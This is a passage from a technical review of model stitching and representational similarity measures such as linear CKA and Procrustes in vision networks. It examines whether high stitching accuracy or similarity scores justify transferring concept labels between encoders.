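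The usual training methods worked poorly when the stitch came early in the network. Direct matching left only a tiny difference between the activations at the stitch, but the later frozen layers seem to have amplified it, and the final outputs differed much more. Task-loss matching did worse, reaching only 25.1% accuracy with DINOv2 as sender, SigLIP 2 as receiver and the stitch after layer 2.

Mai and colleagues solved this by first training the stitch to reproduce the receiver's final output, then training it for the task. Accuracy rose to 51.7% at layer 2 and from 68.6% to 72.0% at layer 18. The stitch had the same form under both training methods, so task-loss training alone had failed to find a good stitch that existed at layer 2. A stitch may therefore fail only because training went badly, which weakens Balogh and Jelasity's claim that task-loss matching is still a suitable way to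 show that two representations are not functionally similar.

The stitches here were small two-layer networks, more flexible than an affine map, and they could improve accuracy simply by adapting to satellite photos. As a control, Mai and colleagues inserted the same kind of stitch into a single model at the same position:

| Sender → receiver | Stitch after layer 14 | Stitch after layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
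| DINOv2 → DINOv2 | 59.7% | 69.9% |
| SigLIP 2 → SigLIP 2 | 62.0% | 68.9% |
| CLIP → CLIP | 63.1% | 60.7% |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP 2 | 68.0% | 71.8% |
| SigLIP 2 → DINOv2 | 69.6% | 72.2% |
| DINOv2 → CLIP | 68.1% | 71.9% |
| CLIP → DINOv2 | 65.8% | 64.0% |

The mixed pairs generally beat both of their single-model controls, except when CLIP was the sender. Mai and colleagues attribute the improvement to the two models' complementary strengths.

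That explanation needs care because the receiver's later layers get all their information about a photo from the sender and can't restore a detail the sender has lost. If DINOv2 followed by SigLIP 2 beats DINOv2 alone, the useful information was already in DINOv2's activations, and SigLIP 2's layers made it easier for the classifier to use. The results with CLIP fit this account. After layer 22, CLIP did well as the receiver for DINOv2, at 71.9%, but reached only 64.0% as the sender, below DINOv2's own control. Mai and colleagues suggest that a weaker encoder may discard information that a stronger receiver can't recover.

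The single-model controls with a stitch after layer 6 were evidently not well trained. The stitch could in principle have left the activations unchanged, which would have preserved the original model's accuracy. But the DINOv2 control reached 41.5% and the SigLIP 2 control 50.5%, both below the accuracy without a stitch. Some of the mixed pairs' advantage at that depth may therefore come from easier training.

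At layer 22 the advantage is small but probably real. For SigLIP 2 followed by DINOv2, exactly one of the two controls was right on 313 of the 1,612 test photos, and the stitched network was right on 194 of those 313 (62%). It also got 47 photos right that both controls got wrong, but got 40 wrong that both got right. Most of the gain therefore came from photos that only one control got right. That could happen if the two models extract different things from a photo, which would be a reason for caution about transferring names between them.

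The most encouraging result for label transfer came from stitches trained only to reproduce the receiver's final output, with no category labels. Mai and colleagues trained such stitches after layer 22 on 1.1 million general images. With DINOv2 as sender and SigLIP 2 as receiver, the general stitch reached 53.8% accuracy on satellite photos, compared with 54.7% for a stitch trained on satellite photos and 53.5% for SigLIP 2 itself. In a test on 106 species of moths and butterflies, the general stitch scored 77.5% and the specialised one 77.3%. A stitch that works on two such different collections is unlikely to depend on accidental correlations in either. But the researchers trained a new classifier on the output each time, so they didn't test whether SigLIP 2's own text labels still matched the right images after stitching.

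## Stitching between models that encode different information

A stitched network can match its receiver's accuracy even when sender and receiver recognise categories by different cues. This is hard to demonstrate with ordinary photographs, because nobody knows for certain which cues a network uses. Smith and colleagues therefore started with images whose cues they controlled. They joined networks of the same design at matching points, and called two networks compatible if the stitched network was at least as accurate as the receiver alone.

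### A colour network joined to a digit network

The images come from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In the main set, every digit has its own background colour, with 0 always on red and 1 always on green, so a network can get the right answer from either cue. Three more sets control which cue a network learns:

| Set | Digit | Background | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | Shown | Matches the digit | Digit or colour |
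| Digit | Shown | Unrelated to the digit | Digit |
| Colour | Shown | Unrelated to the digit | Colour |
| Colour-Only | None | Plain colour | Colour |

Smith and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on each set, chose the digit network as receiver, and trained and tested the stitch on Correlated images. The digit network alone classified 97.8% of these correctly. With the stitch before the first residual block, accuracy rose to 99.9% whether the sender was the colour network or the network trained only on plain colour patches. Accuracy was also higher than the digit network's own with both senders at the four later positions.

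A possible explanation is that the colour network passes on the digit's shape without using it. Before the first residual block, the sender has applied only one convolution and a pooling step, which can hardly erase a digit. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on an untrained ResNet-18, the probes recognised 97.9% of greyscale digits at the first position and still recognised 82.9% at the last. The experiment therefore shows that stitching can miss a difference in the cues that two networks use, but it does not show that the sender lacked the receiver's cue.

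Stitching the same two networks in both directions gives contradictory results about which has the better representation. Bansal and colleagues treat a stitched network that beats its receiver as a sign that the sender's representation is better. By that rule, the Colour-Only network beats the digit network, because using it as the sender raised accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%. But the digit network also beats the Colour-Only network, because reversing the roles raised accuracy on the same images from 68.6% to 98.5%. Stitching the digit network to itself raised its accuracy too, to 99.5%. The stitch must have done more than translate, perhaps by picking up the background colour, which is informative in these images.

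Restricting the stitch further doesn't solve the problem. Smith and colleagues penalised the size of the stitch's weights and compared a colour network joined to a digit network with a colour network joined to itself. Under the weakest penalty, both pairs reached at least 99.9% accuracy at every position. The strongest penalty sharply reduced the accuracy of both at most positions. Under the intermediate penalty, the colour-digit pair was more accurate than the colour-colour pair at four of six positions.

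### Stitching without any digits

To rule out leaked shape information, Smith and colleagues removed the digits from the stitching data, leaving only colour patches. The sender was a Colour-Only network, the receiver was trained on greyscale digits, and the stitch had to map each colour to one of the receiver's ten classes. The stitched network scored 100% on the patches at every position, compared with the receiver's 99.0% on its own greyscale digits.

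An untrained sender also reached 100% at every position, as did the greyscale digit network when it served as its own sender. Linear probes recovered the colour perfectly from every layer of an untrained ResNet-18, so the result doesn't depend on anything the sender has learned. Smith and colleagues think this strengthens their case. They describe the stitch and receiver together as a "complex but fixed probe", which succeeds whenever the sender's activations separate the classes.

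An untrained sender worked as a control for Bansal and colleagues, but an easy cue in the images can make this control fail. With VGG19, an older convolutional design, Smith and colleagues found the expected pattern on digits with random backgrounds, where an untrained sender did worse the deeper the stitch. On Correlated images, however, the untrained sender beat the trained digit network stitched to itself.

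Next, instead of using images, they drew ten random points in activation space, one per class, and generated 6,000 noisy copies around each. When they fed these clusters into the stitch in place of a sender's activations, the digit receiver classified them at least as accurately as its own images.

### Noise, textures and birdsong in larger networks

The next experiments used ResNet-50s. For the first, Smith and colleagues generated 1,000 noise clusters to match ImageNet's 1,000 categories. For two others they used Stylized ImageNet, a version of the collection in which local texture no longer predicts the category, so that networks have to rely more on shape. The last one joined an ImageNet network, given photos from ten categories, to a network that identifies ten bird species from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by position:

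| Sender → receiver | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Classifier | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 4.77 | 4.11 | 96.59 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.13 |
| ImageNet → Stylized | 58.39 | 58.61 | 61.53 | 65.31 | 70.43 | 74.34 | 60.18 |
| Stylized → ImageNet | 10.61 | 11.23 | 17.60 | 30.26 | 45.45 | 49.17 | 76.13 |
| ImageNet → birdsong | 15.40 | 19.00 | 25.00 | 46.20 | 75.60 | 88.40 | 77.98 |

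Each column names the part of the receiver that follows the stitch. The baseline is the receiver's accuracy on its own task, except in the second row, where Smith and colleagues used the Stylized network's accuracy on ordinary photos because it was higher.

The results in the "Classifier" column have a simple explanation. At that position nothing remains of the receiver except a linear classifier with a weight matrix $C$, which has one row per class. Let $P$ be the weight matrix of any linear probe trained on the sender's features. If the rows of $C$ are linearly independent, the stitch

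$$A = C^\top (CC^\top)^{-1} P$$

gives $CA = P$. The stitch's offset can reproduce the probe's offset in the same way. The stitched network can therefore imitate every linear probe on the sender, whatever task the receiver learned. The birdsong network's 88.40%, its only result above the baseline, is at this position. It shows that a linear classifier can separate ten categories of photos using an ImageNet network's features, which is no surprise and has nothing to do with birdsong.

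Stitching between the ImageNet and Stylized networks failed in one direction. With the Stylized network as sender, stitched accuracy was at most 49.17%, far below the ImageNet receiver's own 76.13%. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the Stylized network's poor separation of classes, since it gets only 56.18% right on its own task. With the ImageNet network as sender, stitched accuracy reached 74.34%, close to that network's own 76.13%. At this last position, stitched accuracy follows the sender's ability to separate classes, as expected from the probe argument.

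To test the explanation, Smith and colleagues widened the noise clusters to make them overlap more. When they stitched the noise into a digit network before its third block, accuracy fell from 99.7% at a radius of 0.5 to 96.0% at a radius of 1.0. The network scores 98% by itself, so by choosing the radius, an experimenter can make random noise look more or less compatible with the network than its own activations are. The test used one stitching position and one digit network, though a colour network gave a similar decline.

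Cluster separation can't explain every failure. The noise clusters should be about equally easy to separate wherever they enter the ImageNet network, but accuracy was below 5% at the first two positions. Smith and colleagues suspect that longer training would help there. They also had mixed results when they stitched noise into some VGG19 networks. They suggest that larger grids of activations may be harder for the stitch because a 1×1 convolution can only mix the channels at each position.

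Smith and colleagues reject the Platonic Representation Hypothesis as an explanation for their stitches because photos, birdsong and random noise share no reality for models to converge on. They acknowledge that the hypothesis rests mainly on geometric comparisons of representations, so their experiments weaken only the stitching evidence for it.

### Reading every digit as the next one

In the experiment that matters most for label transfer, Smith and colleagues stitched a trained digit network to itself using the wrong labels. They cut the network in two, joined the halves with a stitch, and trained the stitch on the usual greyscale digits with each label moved up by one, so a 7 was labelled 8 and a 9 was labelled 0. Conditions were otherwise as favourable to stitching as possible, because both halves came from the same network and that network had been trained on the same images.

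The stitched network still matched the original network's 99% accuracy in the later layers, but it always lost some accuracy in the early layers. The researchers repeated the test with networks trained on Correlated and Colour-Only images, whose baseline accuracy was 100%, and again found compatible stitches. A Colour-Only network could sometimes reach perfect accuracy even with the stitch before the first block, which meant it now treated red as green. Shifts of two and three gave similar results. The researchers tried every possible shift for one digit network, and the accuracy curves looked alike for all except a shift of zero.

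Suppose someone uses this stitch to transfer labels from the second half, whose activations are already named, to the unlabelled first half. The stitch maps the first half's 7s to the activations named "8", and the stitched network is as accurate as the original. If they assume that a successful stitch matches representations that stand for the same thing, they will name the first half's cluster of 7s "8" and its 8s "9", and all ten names will be wrong.

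Every class in this experiment has a correct counterpart, unlike in the colour and noise experiments, where one could object that there was no correct name to transfer because a patch of green has no digit. The map that finds all the counterparts is the identity, which leaves the activations unchanged, and linear CKA between a layer and itself is exactly 1. Both similarity scores are therefore as good as they can be, but the names are still wrong. The scores indicate that a good map exists between two layers, but a label depends on which map one uses.

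The equations for stitching class averages explain why accuracy doesn't identify the right map. As before, $m_k$ is the sender's average for class $k$ and $t_k$ is a point that the receiver assigns to that class. Let $\pi$ be any reordering of the ten classes. The stitch now has to satisfy

$$A(m_k - m_{10}) = t_{\pi(k)} - t_{\pi(10)}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, 9 .$$

Whether these conditions have a solution depends only on the sender's averages on the left, so if one ordering works, all $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ do. Exactly one ordering gives every class its right name, and 1,334,961 give every class a wrong name. If the clusters are tight enough, all of these maps have about the same accuracy when each is scored against its own labels.

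Almudévar and Ortega reach a related conclusion through information theory. They prove that training a stitch with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, amounts to minimising

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z_2 \to Y \mid Z_1) ,$$

the usable information about the labels $Y$ that the receiver's representation $Z_2$ adds to the sender's representation $Z_1$. The image appears in this quantity only through the two representations and the labels. Renaming the classes one-to-one doesn't change how much information a representation contains about them. The amount of *usable* information stays the same too, provided that the permitted stitches are flexible enough to carry out the renaming.

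That condition probably explains why shifted labels reduce accuracy in early layers. In a late layer, an affine map only has to rearrange clusters. In an early layer, the activations still resemble a drawing of the digit, and a 1×1 convolution can't turn a 7 into an 8 because it treats each position separately. It can still recolour a uniform patch, which would explain why Colour-Only networks did better in those layers. Smith and colleagues suggest that classes vary in how well they cluster in early layers, but did not investigate this.

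After the shift, a name for part of a digit can still be correct for some digits by chance. For example, the receiver might have a feature named "closed loop" that responds to 0, 6, 8 and 9. With a shift of one, the stitch maps images of 9, 5, 7 and 8 to where the receiver represents 0, 6, 8 and 9, respectively. The feature now responds to 5 and 7, which have no loop, and misses 0 and 6, which do. The name is still right for the other six digits, so someone who tested it only on 8s and 9s would find nothing wrong.

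A researcher would not shift the labels by accident. In an ordinary stitching test, the researcher trains the stitch with the correct labels, which make it map the sender's 7s to the receiver's 7s. Because the labels supply the correct class names, those names are not evidence that the two networks represent digits alike.

A stitch can mismatch concepts that the labels don't cover without losing accuracy. Suppose the receiver's stripe feature lies along a direction $u$ that has no effect on the receiver's output. If $A$ is an accurate stitch, then $A + uw^\top$ is equally accurate for every vector $w$. If $w$ is the sender's direction for indoor scenes, the receiver's stripe feature will respond to indoor scenes. A penalty on large weights makes this mismatch less likely by favouring a stitch that leaves the stripe feature unused, but then the feature has no match from which to transfer a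 text label.

Alignment maps are fitted by direct matching, which avoids the shifted match because it gives the identity, with no error, when a layer is joined to itself. The experiment is therefore not evidence against those maps. Even with correct labels, training for accuracy moved some of Balogh and Jelasity's self-stitches away from the identity, where they had started.

Shifted labels would be a useful control in other stitching experiments. If a stitch between two encoders is as accurate with shifted labels as with correct ones, its accuracy is no evidence that the classes correspond. If shifting the labels lowers accuracy, the layers must share some structure beyond having separate clusters.

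Arbitrary pairings also work for autoencoders, which compress an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct it. Smith and colleagues joined an encoder trained on pictures of clothing to a decoder trained on digits. One version paired categories arbitrarily, for example bags with 0 and coats with 1, and the other paired individual points to minimise the total distance between them. Both produced recognisable digits from clothing, and the second gave sharper ones. The digit decoder also worked with an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 photos. The researchers judged these results only by eye.

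### Tests outside the original protocol

A stitch is usually trained and tested on the receiver's own task, but several of these experiments use a task the receiver never learned, such as classifying colour patches with a digit network or photographs with a birdsong network. A defender of stitching can object that nobody claimed such pairs were similar, and that a stitch trained on a new task measures something else. The baselines also come from different data than the stitched scores. For example, the digit receiver scored 99.0% on digits, while the stitched network scored 100% on colours.

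Smith and colleagues reply that the departure is deliberate. If the images contain the receiver's usual cue, a critic can say that the sender leaked it, and only removing the cue rules this out. They chose the receiver's accuracy on its own task as the baseline because the alternative would have been too easy to beat. The birdsong network alone gets 6.59% of the photographs right, which is worse than guessing. They base their claims on the controlled experiments and offer the larger ones as supporting evidence.

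The reply justifies using the tests to demonstrate how stitching works. They show that the stitch and the rest of the receiver can assign ten clusters to ten answers without any shared cue. But they don't establish that an ordinary stitching test succeeds for that reason, because the images in an ordinary test contain the receiver's cue, and that cue may well reach the rest of the receiver through the stitch.

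Two groups of results are close enough to the original protocol that the objection does not rule them out. In the first, the colour networks worked as senders for the digit network on images that contained both cues, with the same ten answers the receiver had learned. VGG19 networks mostly gave the same result, while the result for a smaller LeNet-style network depended more on where the networks were stitched. Its receiver scored 88.2%, and stitching the colour sender to it gave 97.9% at the second convolution but only 76.9% at the first. In the second group, the ImageNet network worked as a sender for the Stylized network from the third block onwards, using ordinary photos and the same 1,000 categories. In both groups, a sender and a receiver with different biases counted as compatible, although the sender might still have encoded the receiver's cue.

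A leak would matter less for label transfer than for judging whether the two networks contain similar information. If a direction follows background colour, labelling it "7" is wrong even if the shape of the 7 is available elsewhere in the layer.

The shifted-label test differs from the protocol only in its labels. It mainly shows that high stitching accuracy doesn't establish which representations correspond. It isn't evidence that standard tests rate dissimilar networks as similar, because the two halves come from the same network.

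The same distinction applies to the four large encoders that Mai and colleagues call "reliably stitchable". The clustering explanation remains possible for the stitches they trained on category labels. It is less plausible for those they trained to reproduce the receiver's final output for each photo, because an arbitrary reordering would give the wrong output. Even those stitches could rely on the wrong cue if two cues always appear together in the training images.

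### Comparing what two models ignore

Athanasiadis and colleagues developed invariance-aware stitching to address correlated cues. An invariance is a change to the image that leaves a model's activations the same. A network that responds only to background colour, for example, is invariant to the digit. Ordinary stitching tests forward compatibility, meaning that a stitch can make the sender's activations usable by the receiver. The new method adds a backward requirement that two images that produce matching activations in the sender should also produce matching activations in the receiver.

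Let $f$ be the sender up to the stitch. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each training image $x$, the researchers record the sender's activations $f(x)$.
2. They start from random pixels and adjust them over 200 steps to obtain an image $x'$ with nearly the same activations, so that $\lVert f(x') - f(x) \rVert / \lVert f(x) \rVert \le \rho$ for a small tolerance $\rho$.
3. They train the stitch on the generated images, using the receiver's own response to $x'$ as the target.
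4. They measure how closely the stitched network's class probabilities agree with the receiver's on ordinary test images.

Suppose the sender uses only colour, the receiver uses only shape, and $x$ is a 1 on a green background. The generated image has to reproduce the sender's response to green but need not contain a 1, so the receiver will probably respond to it quite differently than to $x$. The stitch learns to translate the sender's activations for green into the receiver's response to the generated image. The sender's activations are nearly the same for a real 1 on green, so the stitched network produces nearly the same output for it as for the generated image. On its own, the receiver classifies the real image as a 1, so the stitched network and the receiver disagree and the score is low.

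The target in the third step must come from the receiver. It can be the receiver's activations at the stitch or at several later layers, or its final probabilities. When Athanasiadis and colleagues used the true class labels instead, the method behaved much like ordinary stitching, even on the generated images. The label of $x$ is the same whether or not the receiver can recognise anything in $x'$, so it can't reveal a difference in invariances.

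They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on 100 ImageNet categories, using both convolutional networks and vision transformers. For networks that relied on different information, agreement dropped more sharply than under ordinary stitching. They also added small pixel patterns that revealed the class and that neither network had been trained on. Ordinary stitches used the patterns with every network design. Invariance-aware stitches that used the receiver's activations as targets made little use of them, except in a small vision transformer, where only the activations at the stitch worked well as a target. Stitches that used final probabilities as targets still relied on the patterns, but less than ordinary stitches did.

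Among Smith and colleagues' experiments, the method is best suited to the colour and digit networks, whose invariances clearly differ. It should also distinguish the ImageNet network from the Stylized one if the ImageNet network ignores the shapes that the Stylized one uses. If the ImageNet network relies more on texture but still encodes shape, the generated images will preserve the shape and the method may miss the difference.

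The method rejects the shifted-label stitch for another reason. The stitch's target is the receiver's response to a 7, so it can't turn the 7 into an 8. The generated images add nothing here, because both halves come from one network and have the same invariances. The method doesn't apply to clustered noise, because there is no sender to generate an image from.

Generating suitable images takes a lot of computation and sometimes fails. As a check, the researchers stitched networks to themselves, giving one half the original images and the other the generated ones. On CIFAR-10, agreement was close to perfect when they matched activations directly. On the ImageNet categories, a stitch trained on class labels diverged noticeably by the early or middle layers. In a large vision transformer, a stitch trained to match final probabilities did not recover even the identity map.

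The backward requirement detects only cues that the receiver uses and the sender ignores. If the labelled model is the receiver, these cues include concepts that the unlabelled model lacks, so detecting them is useful for label transfer. Detecting cues that only the unlabelled model uses requires swapping the roles and running the procedure again.

A good result still doesn't validate individual names, because the score covers the whole layer and depends on the receiver's output. In the bird example, the unlabelled encoder might have both a clear feature for water and a noisy one for broad bills. Each generated image has to reproduce the activations of a real photograph, so the two features stay as correlated as they were in the photographs. The stitch can then predict the labelled model's bill feature mainly from water, which would again give the name "broad bill" to a direction that mostly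 detects water.

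## What high scores do guarantee

A linear CKA of exactly 1 supports most of the argument for label transfer, but only on the images used to compute it. As the score falls below 1, that support quickly disappears for concepts that account for little variance. The known bounds on stitching error apply to the receiving model's task, not to individual concepts.

### A score of exactly 1

A linear CKA of 1 means that $XX^\top = s\,YY^\top$ for some $s > 0$. Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the centered activations of image $i$ in the unlabelled and the labelled model. For any weights $a_i$ on the images,

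$$\Big\lVert \sum_i a_i \tfrac{x_i}{\sqrt{s}} \Big\rVert^2 = \tfrac{1}{s}\, a^\top XX^\top a = a^\top YY^\top a = \Big\lVert \sum_i a_i y_i \Big\rVert^2 .$$

Sending each $x_i/\sqrt{s}$ to $y_i$ therefore preserves the length of every weighted sum. A linear map with this property is a rotation between the spaces that the two sets of activations span. Writing $Q$ for its matrix gives $Y = XQ/\sqrt{s}$, and for every direction $t$ in the labelled model,

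$$Yt = X\,(Qt/\sqrt{s}) .$$

The alignment map therefore has no error on these images. If $t$ is CLIP's vector for "striped", the direction $Qt/\sqrt{s}$ in the unlabelled model gives every photo the same score as CLIP, apart from a constant. A linear probe does equally well on either model, even with a penalty on large weights, if the penalty is rescaled to match. So the second and third steps of the argument hold. The concept is as readable from one model as from the other, and the map matches the right directions to each other.

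A high CKA score does not justify copying names between single units, because a rotation can mix units without lowering CKA. Suppose the labelled model has one unit for stripes and another for indoor scenes, uncorrelated and with equal variance. The unlabelled model's two units could be their sum and their difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$. CKA is then 1, but each unlabelled unit correlates at 0.71 in absolute value with both labelled units, so neither name fits either unlabelled unit.

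The fourth step, that both directions follow the same cue, can still fail. In the bird example, if bill shape and background had agreed in all 1,000 photographs, a bill encoder and a water encoder would have had a CKA of exactly 1, compared with 0 on the balanced photographs. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, state formally that a CKA score computed for two networks on a finite set of images guarantees nothing about their activations on other images, unless the set is rich enough to determine how the networks behave elsewhere. If the score were 1 over a distribution that covered every possible image, the two directions would give matching scores everywhere and the fourth step would hold too, but no ordinary photo collection comes close to that coverage.

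### How the guarantee fades below 1

For scores below 1, a short calculation shows which of the labelled model's components must still be readable. Let $\mu_i$ be the eigenvalue of its $i$-th component, and let $R_i^2$ be the share of that component's variance that a linear regression on the unlabelled activations predicts. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}^2 \le \frac{\sum_i \mu_i^2 R_i^2}{\sum_i \mu_i^2} .$$

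To prove this, let $P$ be the projection onto the lists of image scores that are linear readouts of $X$. Since $XX^\top = P\,XX^\top P$, the inner product $\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle$ equals $\langle XX^\top, P\,YY^\top P\rangle$, which is at most $\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F \lVert YY^\top P\rVert_F$. The square of the last factor is $\sum_i \mu_i^2 R_i^2$. Dividing by the norms of the two Gram matrices gives the result.

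No $R_i^2$ exceeds 1, so the inequality also yields a guarantee for a single component $k$:

$$R_k^2 \ge 1 - \frac{1 - \mathrm{CKA}^2}{w_k}, \qquad w_k = \frac{\mu_k^2}{\sum_i \mu_i^2} .$$

If the labelled model has 768 components with variances proportional to $1/i$, as in the earlier examples, the guarantees are these:

| Linear CKA | Components with any guarantee | Least $R^2$ for component 2 | Least $R^2$ for component 10 |
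|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | First 2 | 0.36 | None |
| 0.99 | First 5 | 0.87 | None |
| 0.999 | First 17 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 0.9999 | First 55 | More than 0.99 | 0.97 |

The cut-off for component $k$ can't be lowered, because deleting that component from the labelled model produces exactly the cut-off score. The unlabelled model may well contain more than these minimums, but the CKA score alone can't establish that. The guarantee is also uninformative when there are too few images. With 1,000 images and 2,048 features, a regression can usually fit any list of scores perfectly, whatever the two models have in common.

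### Average tasks and particular tasks

Linear CKA can also be interpreted as an average over random targets, which explains why it can be high while one concept is missing. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) take a target $z$, which assigns a number to each image, fit the best linear readout of $z$ from each model, and compute the inner product of the two readouts. If the fit penalises only the size of the weights, the readout from $X$ is proportional to $XX^\top z$. Averaging the inner product over random targets with uncorrelated entries, then normalising, gives exactly linear CKA. Penalising the size of the readout's output instead gives the mean squared correlation from CCA.

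A high CKA therefore guarantees that the two models' readouts agree on average over random targets. A label concerns one particular target, such as the list of which photos show stripes. Harvey and colleagues also derive the best and worst agreement over all targets of a fixed size. With each Gram matrix scaled to norm 1, these are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(XX^\top YY^\top + YY^\top XX^\top\big) .$$

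For the original bird photographs, where the bill and water features correlate at 0.9, the average agreement equals the CKA, 0.81. The best case is 0.855 and the worst is $-0.045$. The worst target is $+1$ for the 25 broad-billed birds on land, $-1$ for the 25 pointed-billed birds on water and 0 for all other photos. Those 50 photos are the only ones that distinguish the bill from the water, and the average over random targets gives them no special weight. On the worst target, one encoder's readout rises with broad bills and the other's falls with water, so the two disagree about most of the collection.

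### From CKA to Procrustes and ridge regression

Yamins and Nayebi prove that when linear CKA is near 1, two other measures must also be high. The first is Procrustes similarity, which here allows scaling as well as rotation. The second is ridge regression, which predicts one set of activations from the other using a linear map with a penalty on large weights. They reason that if the Gram matrices nearly match, a rotation and a scaling nearly match the activations. The best affine map fits at least as well, because affine maps include rotations with scaling.

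Cloos and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They adjusted artificial data to reach two chosen similarity scores at once against one set of monkey recordings. A high angular Procrustes score implied a high CKA score, but not the reverse.

The two results fit together because the proof of Yamins and Nayebi has a constant that depends on dimension. Let $r$ be the rank of the difference between the two Gram matrices after rescaling, which is at most the two models' feature counts added together, and let $\mathrm{PR}$ be the labelled model's participation ratio. Dividing their bound by the labelled model's total variance gives

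$$1 - R^2 \le \sqrt{\frac{2r\,(1 - \mathrm{CKA})}{\mathrm{PR}}} ,$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the labelled model's variance that the best affine map predicts. For two 768-feature models with the $1/i$ spectrum, $r$ can be 1,536 and the participation ratio is about 32. At a CKA of 0.95, the right-hand side is 2.2, so the bound is empty. It limits the unpredicted share to 98% at 0.99, 31% at 0.999 and 10% at 0.9999. The theorem therefore describes the last stretch before 1, while Cloos and colleagues explored the whole range.

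In the earlier example of two models that share only their first twelve components, CKA is 0.95, but normalized Bures similarity, the cosine of the angular Procrustes distance, is 0.43. Normalized Bures similarity weights components by variance, while CKA weights them by squared variance. The angular Procrustes score, on the 0-to-1 scale that Cloos and colleagues use, is only 0.28. Harvey and colleagues reach a compatible result through decoding, where a small Procrustes distance implies a small average distance between readouts, but the converse holds only for representations with a low participation ratio.

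The guarantees for regression also cover only the data used for fitting. In the joint optimisation by Cloos and colleagues, when the angular Procrustes score was 0.9, ordinary linear regression had to score at least 0.9, but regularised regression tested on held-out experimental conditions could score almost any value. The theorem of Yamins and Nayebi concerns the best affine fit to the images at hand. A transferred label has to work on new images, so the held-out score is the relevant one, and neither CKA nor Procrustes similarity guarantees that it will be high.

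### A bound on stitching error

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, connect alignment between representations to success at stitching. They assume a linear stitch and squared loss. They also assume that the receiver's remaining layers are Lipschitz with constant $\kappa$, meaning that a change in their input changes their output by at most $\kappa$ times as much. Let $\mathcal{R}_2$ be the receiver's own error and $\tilde A$ the average squared error left after predicting the receiver's activations linearly from the sender's. Their bound is equivalent to

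$$\sqrt{\mathcal{R}_{\text{stitch}}} \le \sqrt{\mathcal{R}_2} + \kappa \sqrt{\tilde A} .$$

The proof uses the directly matched stitch. Its output differs from the receiver's normal activations by $\tilde A$ on average, and the remaining layers can magnify that difference by at most $\kappa^2$. The best stitch for the task does at least as well as this one.

Insulla and colleagues describe this as a bound by kernel alignment. $\tilde A$ is computed from the same covariances between the models as CKA, but it weights each component by the receiver's variance alone, so the two scores differ. A bound in terms of CKA requires an additional result, such as Yamins and Nayebi's, and the combined bound is informative only when CKA is very close to 1.

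The constant $\kappa$ matters just as much. Suppose the receiver's error is 0.04 and $\tilde A$ is 0.01. The stitched error is at most 0.09 with $\kappa = 1$, but the bound rises to 1.44 with $\kappa = 10$, which may be worse than ignoring the image. Each layer after the stitch can multiply $\kappa$, so the bound may be very loose for an early stitch in a deep network. Mai and colleagues saw such magnification in that setting.

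A second theorem compares the two models' errors. If the sender's later layers could compute the same function as the stitch followed by the receiver's remaining layers, the stitched network can't beat the best version of the sender. The sender's error can therefore exceed the receiver's by no more than the stitching bound allows. Insulla and colleagues summarise this informally by saying that alignment at similar depths limits the difference in error.

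Both theorems concern the error on one task, and a concept affects that error only through the receiver's output. A small $\tilde A$ is more useful for label transfer than the low stitching error it implies, because it limits the error along every direction in the receiver. For any unit-length direction $t$, the mean squared difference between the mapped score and the true score is at most $\tilde A$. If the scores along "striped" have variance $v$, the map predicts at least a fraction $1 - \tilde A/v$ of that variance. With $\tilde A = 0.01$, this bound guarantees 90% for a concept with variance 0.1, but nothing for one with variance 0.01.

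Insulla and colleagues note that similarity in alignment implies similarity in stitching, but not the reverse. A successful stitch doesn't imply a small $\tilde A$, because other maps may also produce the right answers. Smith and colleagues' experiments stitching noise and birdsong networks are examples of stitching that succeeds without alignment.

### How well CKA tracks behaviour

Guarantees cover the worst case, so a measure with weak guarantees might still work well on trained networks. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 similarity measures on image, language and graph networks. Averaged over all the tests, linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs.

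Two of the tests used ten networks that differed only in their random seed. A good measure should give lower similarity to pairs that differ more in accuracy or in their predicted class probabilities. In three other tests, the researchers trained groups of networks differently and checked whether pairs from the same group scored higher than pairs from different groups. They reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect separation. The table gives CKA's median result across the vision architectures, with the range in brackets:

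| What CKA should detect | ImageNet-100 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy (rank correlation) | 0.03 (−0.26 to 0.36) | 0.23 (−0.20 to 0.90) |
| Difference in class probabilities (rank correlation) | 0.04 (−0.13 to 0.30) | 0.47 (0.13 to 0.89) |
| Training on random labels (separation) | 1.00 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.69 (0.42 to 1.00) |
| Reliance on a shortcut (separation) | 1.00 (0.87 to 1.00) | 1.00 (0.74 to 1.00) |
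| Amount of image augmentation (separation) | 0.73 (0.37 to 0.99) | 0.69 (0.45 to 1.00) |

The first two rows give little reason to infer behaviour from a CKA score, though the test is hard because networks that differ only by seed behave similarly. Jaccard similarity, which compares each image's nearest neighbours in the two models, had the best overall rank for vision. On ImageNet-100, its median correlation was 0.32 with differences in class probabilities and −0.04 with differences in accuracy. CKA's correlation of 0.90 comes from a large vision transformer on which most of the measures did well.

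The shortcut result is the best evidence in CKA's favour. The researchers trained groups of networks on images with an added artificial feature, which indicated the correct label at a different rate for each group. CKA separated the groups almost perfectly, so it can detect differences in the cues that networks rely on.

The choice of test images probably explains much of CKA's success on this benchmark. Klabunde and colleagues computed the activations on images with randomly assigned shortcuts, so the shortcut no longer matched the real content. That fits the pixel experiment of Dujmović and colleagues, where the score fell once the shortcut was missing. A CKA value is therefore much better evidence about which cues networks rely on if the test images separate those cues. Even then, the benchmark shows only that CKA ranks pairs of networks correctly, and only for the last layer. It doesn't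 give a threshold above which two networks rely on the same cue.

### If capable encoders converge

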